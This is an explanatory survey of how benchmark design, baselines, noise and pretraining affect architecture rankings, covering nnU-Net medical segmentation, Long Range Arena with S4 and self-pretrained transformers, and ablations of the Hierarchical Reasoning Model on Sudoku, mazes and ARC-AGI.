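In medical image segmentation, a network marks which parts of a scan belong to an organ, a tumour or another structure. A U-Net is a convolutional network (CNN) that compresses an image into coarse features and then expands them into a full-size map of labels. nnU-Net, a tool released in 2018, configures a U-Net for a new dataset by using the dataset's properties to choose settings such as the image resolution and how much of the scan the network processes at once. This gives researchers a well-configured baseline, which reduces the kind of unequal tuning seen in language modelling and makes it easier to see how much a ranking depends on the dataset.

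### Scoring overlap on a few hundred scans

The usual measure is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × |R ∩ P| / (|R| + |P|)

R is the set of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that an expert marked, and P is the set that the network marked. If R has 100 voxels, P has 80, and 72 are in both, the Dice score is (2 × 72)/(100 + 80), or 0.80. Researchers often multiply the score by 100 and report it in Dice points.

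The way Dice scores are averaged can change which architecture ranks first. *MedSegBenchmarker* (2026) compares 10 or 11 architectures on three datasets at two image sizes. Pooling all the pixels before calculating Dice gives large structures more weight than calculating Dice for each image and averaging the results. Switching between these methods changed which architecture ranked first in three of the six combinations of dataset and image size, even though the rankings had correlations of at least 0.93.

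Most labelled datasets have hundreds of samples (Wald, Roy and colleagues, 2025, *Primus*). They are small because labelling a three-dimensional scan takes an experienced radiologist a lot of work (Roy, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2025, *MedNeXt-v2*).

### Nineteen configurations on six datasets

Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, compared 19 configurations of CNNs, transformers and networks with Mamba layers, a recurrent alternative to attention. They used five-fold cross-validation on each dataset. Each training run had to fit on one processor with 40 GB of memory, but training times ranged from 8 to 233 hours. The comparison was not neutral, because Isensee was the lead developer of nnU-Net.

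The table gives Dice points for eight of the configurations on five of the datasets.

| Method | Type | BTCV | ACDC | BraTS | KiTS | AMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net (original) | CNN | 83.1 | 91.5 | 91.2 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| nnU-Net ResEnc L | CNN | 83.4 | 91.7 | 91.1 | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| MedNeXt L (k3) | CNN | 84.7 | 92.7 | 91.4 | 88.3 | 89.6 |
| CoTr | Transformer and CNN | 82.0 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 84.6 | 88.0 |
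| nnFormer | Transformer | 80.9 | 92.4 | 90.2 | 75.9 | 81.6 |
| SwinUNETR | Transformer | 78.9 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| U-Mamba (bottleneck) | Mamba and CNN | 83.5 | 91.8 | 91.3 | 86.2 | 89.1 |
| U-Mamba without Mamba | CNN | 83.7 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 86.0 | 89.0 |

A version of MedNeXt, a CNN with design ideas borrowed from transformers, won on every dataset except KiTS. Isensee and colleagues concluded that the transformers failed to match even the original nnU-Net, which is true on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, ACDC, nnFormer beat every version of nnU-Net.

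Image resolution may explain much of that exception. nnU-Net had used a coarse, uneven resolution for ACDC. Changing it to one millimetre in every direction raised ResEnc L's score from 91.7 to 92.6, level with MedNeXt. When Wald and colleagues later used this resolution, ResEnc L scored 92.5 and nnFormer 92.4.

### Too noisy or too easy

A dataset can separate methods only if their scores differ by more than the noise. Isensee and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

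suitability = standard deviation between methods / standard deviation across folds

The numerator is how much the methods' average scores vary. The denominator is how much each method's score varies over the five folds, averaged across methods. The last column leaves out three configurations from Auto3DSeg, a rival to nnU-Net.

| Dataset | What it shows | Cases | Between methods | Across folds | Ratio | Without Auto3DSeg |
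|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | Abdominal organs | 30 | 2.24 | 2.39 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| LiTS | Liver and liver tumours | 131 | 3.80 | 2.89 | 1.32 | 0.63 |
| ACDC | Heart | 200 | 2.83 | 0.79 | 3.57 | 1.02 |
| AMOS | Abdominal organs | 360 | 2.52 | 0.53 | 4.74 | 4.77 |
| KiTS | Kidneys, tumours and cysts | 489 | 9.03 | 2.07 | 4.35 | 1.63 |
| BraTS | Brain tumours | 1,251 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 1.27 | 0.53 |

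BTCV and BraTS have low ratios for different reasons. A BTCV fold has only six scans, so a method's score varies about as much across folds as average scores vary across methods. BraTS has about 250 cases per fold and much less noise, but 17 of the 19 configurations scored between 90.2 and 91.5. The dataset is saturated, and adding similar cases would not widen the gaps between methods.

Isensee and colleagues recommended KiTS, AMOS and ACDC for comparing methods. KiTS separates methods because it is hard, with scores ranging from 53 to 89. Scores on AMOS and ACDC differ less between methods, but they are also less noisy.

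The evidence that ACDC can tell methods apart is weak, though. Two Auto3DSeg configurations scored about 83 there, while everything else scored above 90, and without Auto3DSeg the ratio drops to 1.02. Weak transformers account for much of the remaining spread on KiTS and AMOS. The published scores for just the ten CNNs trained in nnU-Net give a ratio of about 1.2 on AMOS and below 0.8 on KiTS. A dataset can therefore have a high ratio because it separates poor methods from good ones, even if it cannot rank the good ones.

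In another way, the ratio is too harsh. Every method used the same folds, so differences in fold difficulty largely cancel out when methods are compared. Averaging over five folds reduces the noise further. Among the eight methods in the first table, Kendall's tau with the AMOS ranking is 0.93 for KiTS, 0.75 for BraTS, 0.71 for BTCV and only 0.29 for ACDC. The two datasets that failed the test agree with AMOS much better than ACDC does, though ACDC passed. Most of ACDC's disagreement comes from nnFormer, which ranks second on ACDC and last on AMOS.

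### The missing baseline

A good dataset can't show why a method won. The version of U-Mamba with Mamba layers only at the bottleneck, the most compressed part of the network, beat the original nnU-Net on all six datasets. But U-Mamba also has residual connections, which the original nnU-Net lacks, so the Mamba layers may not explain the wins.

Isensee and colleagues ran a baseline missing from the U-Mamba paper, the same network without its Mamba layers. On KiTS, the network scored 85.98 without the layers and 86.22 with them. On BTCV, it scored 83.69 without them and 83.51 with them. The layers lowered the average score across the six datasets by 0.02 points. Another version, with Mamba layers throughout the encoder (the compressing half of the network), took twice as long to train and did worse than the baseline on five of the six datasets.

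Wald and colleagues tried something similar on nine older networks with transformer blocks. They replaced the blocks with a step that passes its input through unchanged, then retrained the networks on two datasets. Six lost less than 3% of their performance, and some improved. The three that clearly depended on their transformer blocks were among the weakest. Many published comparisons of transformers with CNNs had largely compared one CNN with another.

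The training framework can matter even more than such components. On KiTS, SwinUNETR scored 81.3 when trained in nnU-Net and 52.8 in Auto3DSeg. Auto3DSeg won several competitions in 2023 and can do much better with manual tuning. On one fold of KiTS, Isensee and colleagues raised the score of Auto3DSeg's best network from 83.7 to 87.8 by training it longer on larger image blocks. This took about 247 processor-hours, while a version of nnU-Net reached 87.9 in 11.

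### Noise in architecture search

Noise is especially a problem for programs that search automatically for a good architecture, because they choose between many similar candidates. Dushatskiy, Alderliesten and Bosman (2022), in *Heed the Noise in Performance Evaluations in Neural Architecture Search*, tested such programs on 30 prostate scans and 100 heart scans. On the prostate scans, they trained and ranked the candidates twice, changing the seed for the initial weights and other random steps in training. Among the top 20% of networks, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation below 0.1. Changing the data split instead of the seed had a similar effect.

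A low correlation is more likely within the top 20% alone, because those networks perform almost equally well. But a search has to choose between such networks in its later stages. To test how much repetition helps, Dushatskiy and colleagues compared two networks 30 times in each of three ways. The networks' Dice scores had differed by about 0.01 in a separate, thorough evaluation.

| Evaluation | Training runs per network | Times the better network won |
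|---|---|---|
| One split, one seed | 1 | 17 of 30 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 21 of 30 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, done three times | 15 | 29 of 30 |

A search with a fixed budget can try fewer designs if it tests each one repeatedly. With 3,000 training runs, the networks chosen by one search program averaged 0.777 Dice on the single split used to select them, but only 0.719 after retraining with new seeds and splits. The single split may have been easy, but selecting lucky results probably also inflated the score. With five-fold cross-validation during the search, the averages were 0.728 in the search and 0.722 after retraining. Cross-validation therefore found slightly better networks and estimated their performance much more accurately.

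### How many claims of a better method are false

Published improvements are also typically around 0.01 Dice. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 10% used a significance test. Among papers with a separate test set, the median test set had 62 images.

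For each paper with enough information, they estimated the probability that the runner-up was really as good as the winner or better:

P = T(√n × (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂))

Here n is the number of test images, m₁ and m₂ are the mean Dice scores of the winner and runner-up, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their scores across images, and r is the correlation between the two methods' scores. T is the cumulative Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. A high correlation lowers P because both methods then tend to score low on the same images, which makes the difference between their scores less noisy.

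Suppose the means differ by 0.01, both standard deviations are 0.15 and the correlation is 0.67. With 62 images, P is about 26%. If the scores were uncorrelated, P would be about 36%. With 620 images and the original correlation, P falls to about 2%. Christodoulou and colleagues found in their own simulations that supporting a difference of 0.01 takes about ten times the usual number of test images.

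P was above 5% in 53% of the segmentation papers and above 30% in 25% of them. A paper with P at 6% is still probably right about which method is better, so these figures don't mean that half of the claims are false. The estimates are rough because most papers did not report the correlation or usable standard deviations. Christodoulou and colleagues filled in the missing values using results from other data, though the overall conclusion held when they varied these assumptions. The formula accounts only for the choice of test images, not for training seeds, unequal tuning or test-set reuse, so the true risk could be higher.

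A small test set can be enough to rank methods when the differences between them are large. *TriALS* (2026), a contest to outline liver lesions, had 70 test scans for its main task. The winner came first at all three medical centres that supplied scans, and the order of the top four was stable when the organisers resampled the test cases. Of the 14 entries, 12 used nnU-Net, so the contest mostly compared ways of adapting and training similar networks.

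### Newer transformers and pretraining

Isensee and colleagues trained every network from scratch except SwinUNETR in Auto3DSeg, which loads pretrained weights by default. They warned that transformers might do better with more data or pretraining. Wald and colleagues' PrimusV2, a newer transformer, has since nearly closed the gap without pretraining. It averaged 81.4 Dice points on nine datasets, compared with 81.5 for ResEnc L, 81.7 for MedNeXt and 79.3 for the best older transformer. Removing its transformer blocks lowered scores by about five points on four of the datasets, so they do contribute. But PrimusV2 also uses convolutions to prepare its input, and the original Primus, which relies on them much less, averaged only 79.1. Primus also performed poorly on kidney tumours in *Beyond scalar losses* (2026), a study of how well networks estimate their own uncertainty.

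Wald and colleagues trained the nine older networks on up to 1,000 labelled scans. The benefit of transformer blocks grew with the amount of data in only four of them.

Roy and colleagues report that networks that perform better when trained from scratch also perform better after pretraining on labelled scans. Their closest comparison is between ResEnc L and MedNeXt-v2, a revised MedNeXt, each pretrained on similar data. Averaged over six datasets, MedNeXt-v2 led by 0.7 points from scratch and 0.4 after pretraining. On two of the datasets, the order reversed after pretraining. MedNeXt-v2 overtook ResEnc L on brain metastases. ResEnc L overtook MedNeXt-v2 on dental scans, possibly because the pretrained ResEnc L used larger blocks of each scan. When MedNeXt-v2 also used larger blocks, it regained the lead.

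In a larger experiment, a CNN outperformed a transformer after both were pretrained. *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) pretrained the two models on 2.1 million unlabelled scans. Across 34 segmentation datasets, the CNN averaged 71.5 Dice points and the transformer 67.4, while nnU-Net trained from scratch averaged 69.6. The transformer had more than six times as many weights as the CNN. However, it followed the original Primus design rather than PrimusV2, so part of the gap may come from how it prepares its input. These studies of pretraining and new transformers also share authors with *nnU-Net Revisited*, so they do not independently confirm its ranking.

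The order reversed when Harsy and colleagues used the same two pretrained networks to classify whole scans. Across eight datasets, the transformer averaged 0.748 and the CNN 0.681 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Pretraining improved the transformer's classification, but the pretrained CNN did worse than one trained from scratch. Both networks had been pretrained to fill in missing parts of scans, and Harsy and colleagues suspect this task taught the CNN too little about each scan as a whole.

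## Long Range Arena: training from scratch on small data

Pretraining changed the ranking of some of the medical networks above, and it had a larger effect in Long Range Arena, a benchmark for architectures that process long sequences. For several years, the benchmark's scores made transformers look bad at such sequences, partly because every network started from random weights.

### Six tasks and a ban on pretraining

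A transformer uses attention, which compares every position in a sequence with every other, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. By 2020, researchers had proposed many versions that needed less computation, but had tested them on different tasks. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) introduced a common set of six tasks for comparing them.

| Task | Input | Length | Question | Guessing |
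|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | Nested operations on digits | 2,000 | Which digit is the answer? | 10% |
| Text | A film review, by character | 4,000 | Is it positive? | 50% |
| Retrieval | Two papers, by character | 8,000 | Does one cite the other? | 50% |
| Image | A small grey photo, by pixel | 1,024 | Which of ten objects is it? | 10% |
| Pathfinder | A drawing of dashed lines, by pixel | 1,024 | Does a line join two points? | 50% |
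| Path-X | A larger drawing of the same kind | 16,384 | Does a line join two points? | 50% |

The rules forbid pretraining. Tay and colleagues argued that earlier papers had confused the benefits of an architecture with those of pretraining, and that excluding pretraining would let people without large computers take part. But starting from random weights is also a training choice that can suit some architectures better than others. The training sets are small by current standards, with 25,000 reviews for Text and 45,000 images for Image.

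The standard transformer averaged 54.4% on the first five tasks, and the best of the more efficient versions, BigBird, averaged 55.0%. None of the models did better than guessing on Path-X. Tay and colleagues used fixed hyperparameters and warned that tuning could change the ranking. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) showed that the choice of tasks could change it too. Without ListOps, the Sparse Transformer moves from eighth of 11 to first.

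### How S4 took the lead

A state space model reads a sequence while updating a running summary called the state. In simplified notation:

xₖ = A·xₖ₋₁ + B·uₖ

yₖ = C·xₖ

Here uₖ is the input at step k, xₖ is the state and yₖ is the output. Training adjusts A, B and C. An input from m steps ago affects the current output through C·Aᵐ·B, so A controls how quickly an input's influence fades. If the state is a single number, an input keeps about 0.003% of its influence after 100 steps when A is 0.9, and about 90% when A is 0.999.

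*Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) introduced S4, which starts with a matrix A designed to preserve a compressed record of the whole input. S4 averaged 80.5% on the six tasks, compared with 59.4% for the best earlier model. It was also the first model to solve Path-X, with 88.1% accuracy. Minor hyperparameter changes later raised its average to 86.1%.

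Gu and colleagues trained simple state space models on images, using different starting values for the models' matrices. All the models reached perfect training accuracy, but their validation accuracies differed by more than 15 points. Researchers usually treat the starting values as part of S4's design, although strictly speaking they are part of the training recipe.

### Pretraining on the task's own data

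Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, added a step before the usual training. They hid part of each training sequence (50% of the pixels in images, 15% of the characters in text and 10% of the symbols in ListOps) and had the network fill it in, without using the labels. Then they trained the same network on the labels. This is called self-pretraining because it uses no data from outside the task.

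For transformers of the sizes used in 2020, training to predict hidden items raised the average from 53.7% (counting Path-X as 50%) to 81.3%, and training to predict the next item instead raised it to 81.8%. Amos and colleagues then tried larger transformers with rotary embeddings, a newer way to represent positions. The table compares their scores with S4's, in percent.

| Task | Transformer, 2020 | Larger transformer, from scratch | Larger transformer, self-pretrained | S4, from scratch | S4, self-pretrained |
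|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 36.4 | 47.9 | 61.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Text | 64.3 | 79.1 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 90.3 |
| Retrieval | 57.5 | 82.3 | 91.6 | 90.9 | 88.7 |
| Image | 42.4 | 75.0 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| Pathfinder | 71.4 | 76.6 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.9 |
| Path-X | 50.0 | 84.7 | 93.0 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| Average | 53.7 | 74.3 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 86.8 |

Self-pretraining both models reduced S4's average lead over the larger transformer from 11.8 points to 0.5, and each architecture won three tasks. The transformer has the higher average only if it is self-pretrained and S4 isn't.

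Much of the original gap had nothing to do with pretraining:

S4's lead over the 2020 transformer = gain from a better transformer + lead that remained

86.1 − 53.7 = (74.3 − 53.7) + (86.1 − 74.3)

32.4 = 20.6 + 11.8

Nearly two-thirds of the gap disappeared when Amos and colleagues trained a larger, more modern transformer from scratch. As with the older language models, a weak published baseline had exaggerated the advantage of a new design. The exact share is uncertain because the reported results for Path-X may conflict. The larger transformer scores 84.7% in the table, but according to an appendix, transformers trained from scratch never exceeded 52% training accuracy. The appendix may refer to the smaller version.

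Extra computing time doesn't explain the benefit of self-pretraining. On Image and Text, Amos and colleagues fixed the total number of passes through the data and used a fifth of them to pretrain the model to fill in hidden items. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 84.5% on Image and from 79.1% to 90.2% on Text. S4's accuracy fell by 0.7 points on Image and rose by 2.0 on Text, where the transformer overtook it.

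### When special starting values stop mattering

Amos and colleagues also tested whether S4 needed its elaborate design. They compared it with the diagonal linear recurrent network (DLR), a much simpler state space model, and initialized each with either its recommended values or random ones. These are the average accuracies on ListOps, Text, Image and Path-X.

| Model | Starting values | From scratch | Self-pretrained |
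|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | Recommended | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| DLR | Recommended | 77.3 | 83.4 |
| S4 | Random | 74.3 | 82.8 |
| DLR | Random | 55.0 | 80.5 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the gap between first and last shrinks from 28 points to 4. Most of the special design became redundant. It still helped on Path-X, where self-pretrained S4 scored 96.9% with the recommended values and 91.1% with random ones.

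The built-in preference for remembering distant inputs probably replaces something that pretraining would otherwise teach. A film review has only one label, positive or negative, but hiding 15% of a 2,000-character review gives the network about 300 characters to predict. This gives it much more information about how the parts of a review relate. Consistent with this explanation, S4 itself gained little from self-pretraining when it had all the training data, but up to 30% in relative terms when it had only a small fraction of the data.

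Researchers can also give a transformer such preferences directly. In *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, Zimerman and Wolf (2023) built smoothness and a preference for nearby positions into attention. This narrowed the gap without pretraining or extra trainable weights.

### What labels fail to teach a transformer

*Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (Coser, Zollo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the smaller transformers on every task except Path-X, which required too much compute. Self-pretraining raised the average from 60% to 78%. Comparing the results of Amos and colleagues with the 2020 scores on the same five tasks suggests a larger gain of about 26 points. The difference comes mainly from Retrieval, where the new from-scratch score was 77.6%, compared with 57.5% in 2020.

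The gain appeared quickly on some tasks. Ten passes of self-pretraining raised accuracy on Image from 50% to 71%, and 200 passes raised it only one point further. On Pathfinder, accuracy rose from 67% to 71% after ten passes and reached 85% after 200.

To find out what the network was learning, Coser and colleagues froze the attention weights at their random starting values and trained most of the other weights on labels. Accuracy did not fall on four of the five tasks, and on Image it rose from 50.3% to 53.5%, so the attention weights had apparently learned almost nothing useful from labels on those four tasks. On Pathfinder, the fifth task, accuracy fell from 67% to 50%.

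They then copied parts of a self-pretrained network into a new one. In a one-layer network on Image, copying only the query and key weights, which determine how strongly positions attend to one another, gave 60.7% accuracy. Copying everything gave 60.3%, and copying everything except those weights gave 50.2%. The copied weights made each position attend mainly to its neighbours, which later training on labels could build on.

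A simplified calculation shows why labels may fail to teach this pattern. The classifier averages the outputs of all positions before predicting a label. In a one-layer network, that average is

average output = sum over positions j of (average attention j receives) × (content of j)

Suppose every position starts by attending equally to all the others, then begins to favour its neighbours. Each position still receives about the same total attention, so the average output hardly changes and the label gives almost no signal that the new pattern is better. Training the network to fill in hidden items does give a signal, because it has to get each position right separately.

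The two research teams disagree about how self-pretraining helps. Amos and colleagues found that most networks trained from scratch fitted their training data almost perfectly, and concluded that self-pretraining improved generalisation. Coser and colleagues instead emphasise difficulty fitting the training data. In their three-layer network on the Image task, self-pretraining raised training accuracy from 88% to 96% and held-out accuracy from 50% to 72%, so better fitting probably isn't the whole explanation.

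The evidence is strongest for Image and Pathfinder, where the main tests used five training seeds. Many other results come from one run. All the scores are somewhat optimistic because they are the highest held-out accuracy reached during training.

### What the old ranking could predict

S4's advantage over transformers trained from scratch was repeatable, and it beat even the larger transformer on all six tasks. The advantage did not carry over to language modelling, although many readers took the result as evidence about long sequences in general. In the original S4 paper, S4 had a perplexity of 21.0 on WikiText-103, a much larger corpus than WikiText-2, which was slightly worse than the transformer's 20.5.

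Mamba, a later state space model that changes how it updates its state depending on the input, is a more striking example. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, report that such models are better than S4 and its relatives at language modelling, which often requires picking out particular words. Yet *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) lists scores for five Long Range Arena tasks that average 84.0% for S4 and 66.4% for Mamba. This ranking would have misled someone choosing an architecture for a language model.

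The benchmark has also become less useful for separating the leading designs. *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025) lists averages of 84.9% for S4D, 86.1% for S4 and 86.3% for LRU, a simpler recurrent network. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) had already reported 87.4% for another relative of S4. These gaps are small compared with the 5.6 points that S4 gained from minor hyperparameter changes.

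Researchers still use the benchmark in its original form. *Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* (2025) compares its new design's scores with the transformer scores from 2020, and *WaveSSM* (2026) compares new state space models with S4.

The original comparison is still the relevant one for people who must train from scratch on little data. But a small dataset alone doesn't rule out pretraining, because self-pretraining needs only the training inputs. Its main drawback is the extra time it takes. The full procedure in the 2026 study took about three times as long as ordinary training, though the equal-time experiment suggests that a shorter version can be enough.

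S4 also kept some advantages after self-pretraining. On Image, it led the transformer by nine points when both had about 100,000 weights, but by only two when they had 10 million. On raw speech, S4 stayed about nine points ahead when the networks could use only earlier parts of the recording. Amos and colleagues tried a version of Path-X with 65,536 pixels, where self-pretraining raised S4's score from 67.8% to 87.1%. They could not run the transformer on it because sequences that long required too much computation.

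## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: a hidden test set and a component-by-component check

In Long Range Arena, the benefits of pretraining and a modern baseline had been mistaken for differences between architectures. A similar question arose in June 2025, when *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that a network with 27 million weights beat much larger language models on three kinds of puzzle. The network also started from random weights and was trained on about 1,000 examples per benchmark. The paper credited its brain-inspired design for the results.

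Other researchers then checked the claim by scoring the model on a hidden test set, whose items its developers had never seen. They also ran ablations, removing or replacing one component at a time to measure how much the score depended on each.

### Two modules inside a loop

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two modules, each a four-layer transformer. Each module keeps a state, which holds a list of numbers for every cell of the puzzle. One cycle consists of two fast updates and one slow one:

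z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x), done twice

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), done once

Here x is the encoded puzzle, f_L and f_H are the low-level and high-level modules, and z_L and z_H are their states. HRM runs two cycles and then reads its answer from z_H. Wang and colleagues say the high-level module handles slow, abstract planning and the low-level module handles fast, detailed computation.

An outer loop repeats this process up to 16 times, starting each pass from the previous pass's final states. During training, HRM compares its answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts its weights. It also learns when to stop the loop.

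### How closely the training and test items match

| Benchmark | Task | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | Complete a very hard Sudoku | 1,000 puzzles, each shuffled 1,000 ways | 423,000 puzzles from the same collection |
| Maze-Hard | Find the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze | 1,000 mazes | 1,000 mazes from the same generator |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from two or three pairs of grids and apply it to a new grid | Pairs from 960 tasks, including the 400 test tasks | The withheld answers to the 400 test tasks |

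The Sudoku and maze tests closely match their training data. Wang and colleagues made sure that no test Sudoku was a disguised copy of a training puzzle, for example with its digits relabelled. The ARC-AGI-1 test matches its training data less closely because each task has its own rule.

HRM solved 55.0% of the Sudokus, 74.5% of the mazes and, with two attempts allowed, 40.3% of the ARC-AGI-1 test items. The paper's abstract calls its Sudoku results nearly perfect, but that accuracy came from training on 3.8 million puzzles. A transformer of the same size scored 0%, 0% and 21.0% on the same three benchmarks. It lacked both HRM's modules and its adaptive outer loop, so the comparison couldn't show which of them mattered.

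### Training on the test tasks' own examples

Training HRM on the test tasks' demonstration pairs isn't leakage. The pairs are part of the question, since nobody could work out the rule without them, and the training data didn't include the withheld answers.

Because HRM trains on the tasks' demonstration pairs, its score measures how well the training procedure learns rules from a few examples each. A language model usually receives those pairs as input at test time, with its weights fixed. HRM receives only the new grid and a learned code that identifies the task, so it has to store the rule in its weights during training. A trained HRM therefore can't be used on a task whose code it wasn't trained on, and a new set of tasks requires more training.

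In August 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, which tested how much the other 560 tasks contributed. HRM scored 31% when trained only on the demonstration pairs from the 400 evaluation tasks, compared with 41% when trained on the full training set. ARC Prize concluded that learning from other tasks had limited benefits.

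That conclusion may be too strong, because training on some of the 400 tasks could still improve results on others. ARC Prize guessed that training on each task separately would give about 21%, the score of an earlier method that works this way, but did not run the experiment. If the guess is right, about half of HRM's score depended on learning from other tasks.

### What the hidden tasks tested

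ARC Prize also ran HRM on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, where it scored 32%. The standard error of that score is

√(0.32 × 0.68/100) ≈ 0.047

or 4.7 points. The public score of 41% on 400 tasks has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The standard error of the nine-point drop is therefore √(4.7² + 2.5²), or about 5.3 points, and its 95% margin is about 10 points either way. The true drop could be zero or nearly 20 points. The two sets were also not matched for difficulty, so even a real drop would not establish that HRM was overfit to the public tasks.

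The hidden score is more informative about whether HRM's result was real. According to ARC Prize, a badly overfit model might have scored 10% or less. HRM's 32% is well above that, even allowing for the small sample of 100 tasks. HRM had to train on the hidden tasks' demonstration pairs, so this tested the whole procedure on new tasks rather than one fixed set of weights. On 120 hidden tasks from the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored only 2%, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

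None of this shows that HRM's architecture was responsible. An ordinary transformer with the same training might also have scored 32% on the hidden tasks.

### What replacing the modules tested

To test the architecture, ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with a transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the pipeline, including the outer loop. Without tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM. Most of HRM's apparent advantage did not depend on the two modules, just as most of U-Mamba's did not depend on its Mamba layers.

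*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives the two scores as 35.7% for the transformer and 39.0% for HRM. The gap in the original comparison was 19.3 points, so giving the transformer the same pipeline removed about five-sixths of it.

The remaining 3.3 points are about 13 of the 400 tasks. That difference would be significant in a paired test only if the two networks' results differed on fewer than about 44 tasks. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of its lead. The hierarchy may therefore give a small benefit, but the ablation rules it out as the main reason for the score.

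The outer loop mattered much more. Adding one refinement, for two passes in total, raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training. A model limited to one pass at test time still scored over 15 points higher if it had been trained with more passes.

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found much the same on Sudoku. They replaced the two four-layer modules with a single eight-layer one, which did as well as HRM or slightly better. It trained in 1 hour 48 minutes, compared with 4 hours 21 minutes for HRM.

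### A smaller network and a reversed ranking

Jolicoeur-Martineau went further and built the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces both modules with one two-layer network. TRM keeps two states, one for the current answer and one for intermediate work. One version uses attention, and the other uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which combines the cells with fixed learned weights. The table gives accuracies in percent.

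| Model | Weights | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without the loop | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM with an MLP | 5 or 19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

TRM with attention beat HRM on all four benchmarks with about a quarter of the weights. The MLP version of TRM came first on Sudoku, with 87.4%, but solved none of the mazes. Kendall's tau between the Sudoku and maze rankings of the three recursive models is −0.33. Both benchmarks have closely matched training and test data, and random error can't explain such a large drop in the MLP's score. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests that the MLP has too much capacity for large grids such as the mazes, which have 900 cells compared with 81 in a Sudoku.

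The ablations of the MLP version on Sudoku also show how much depends on training.

| Change to TRM | Sudoku accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4 |
| Separate networks for the two states | 82.4 |
| No averaging of the weights during training | 79.9 |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions | 79.5 |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6 |
| One state instead of two | 71.9 |
| Training signal limited to the final updates | 56.5 |

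With 423,000 test puzzles, the margin of error from the choice of puzzles is about 0.1 points, not counting differences between training runs. The last change caused by far the largest drop. HRM sends its training signal back through only the final update of each module, which assumes that the states have nearly stopped changing by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that they usually haven't, and sent the signal back through a full sequence of updates instead. With HRM's shortcut, TRM scored about the same as HRM, so much of TRM's lead on Sudoku seems to come from how it is trained.

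### Evidence in the hierarchy's favour

The same ablations provide some support for having two states, since TRM lost 15.5 points with only one. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this to a single state having to hold both the answer and the intermediate work. That is a reason to keep them apart, but not to have a slow planner and a fast worker. Using separate networks for the two states also made TRM worse.

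Wang and colleagues also found that in a trained HRM, activity in the high-level state was spread over about three times as many dimensions as activity in the low-level state, a pattern similar to one in the mouse brain. An untrained HRM showed no such difference. They acknowledged that this correlation did not show that the pattern improved performance.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested the states directly by altering them while HRM ran. On Sudoku, setting the high-level state to zero at the last step reduced the share of correct cells by 26 percentage points. Setting the low-level state to zero at any single step they tested reduced it by at most one point. On mazes, they swapped in states from a different maze. From the fifth pass onwards, swapping the low-level state reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, while swapping the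 high-level state had little effect until the last pass.

The two states clearly do different things, but neither has a fixed role as planner or worker, because the low-level state holds the developing path in mazes and the high-level state holds the developing solution in Sudoku. A component can also have an identifiable function without making the network more accurate, because another design may perform that function in a different part of the network.

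Rodrigues and Kang's own comparison suggests this. A recurrent transformer with one state solved 51.4% of 500 Sudokus, slightly more than HRM, while a single-pass transformer solved at most 0.4%. This is strong evidence that repeated passes help. The small lead over HRM means little, because Rodrigues and Kang reported the recurrent transformer's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) on the same 500 puzzles, and its accuracy ranged from 25.4% to 51.4% depending on when they stopped training.

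### How these models fail

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM could solve extremely hard Sudokus but sometimes failed on a puzzle with one empty cell. It had trained only on hard puzzles and had not learned to keep a nearly complete answer unchanged. On hard puzzles, its error often stayed about the same for many passes and then dropped suddenly to zero. Averaging over many puzzles made this progress look gradual. In other cases, HRM got stuck on a wrong answer.

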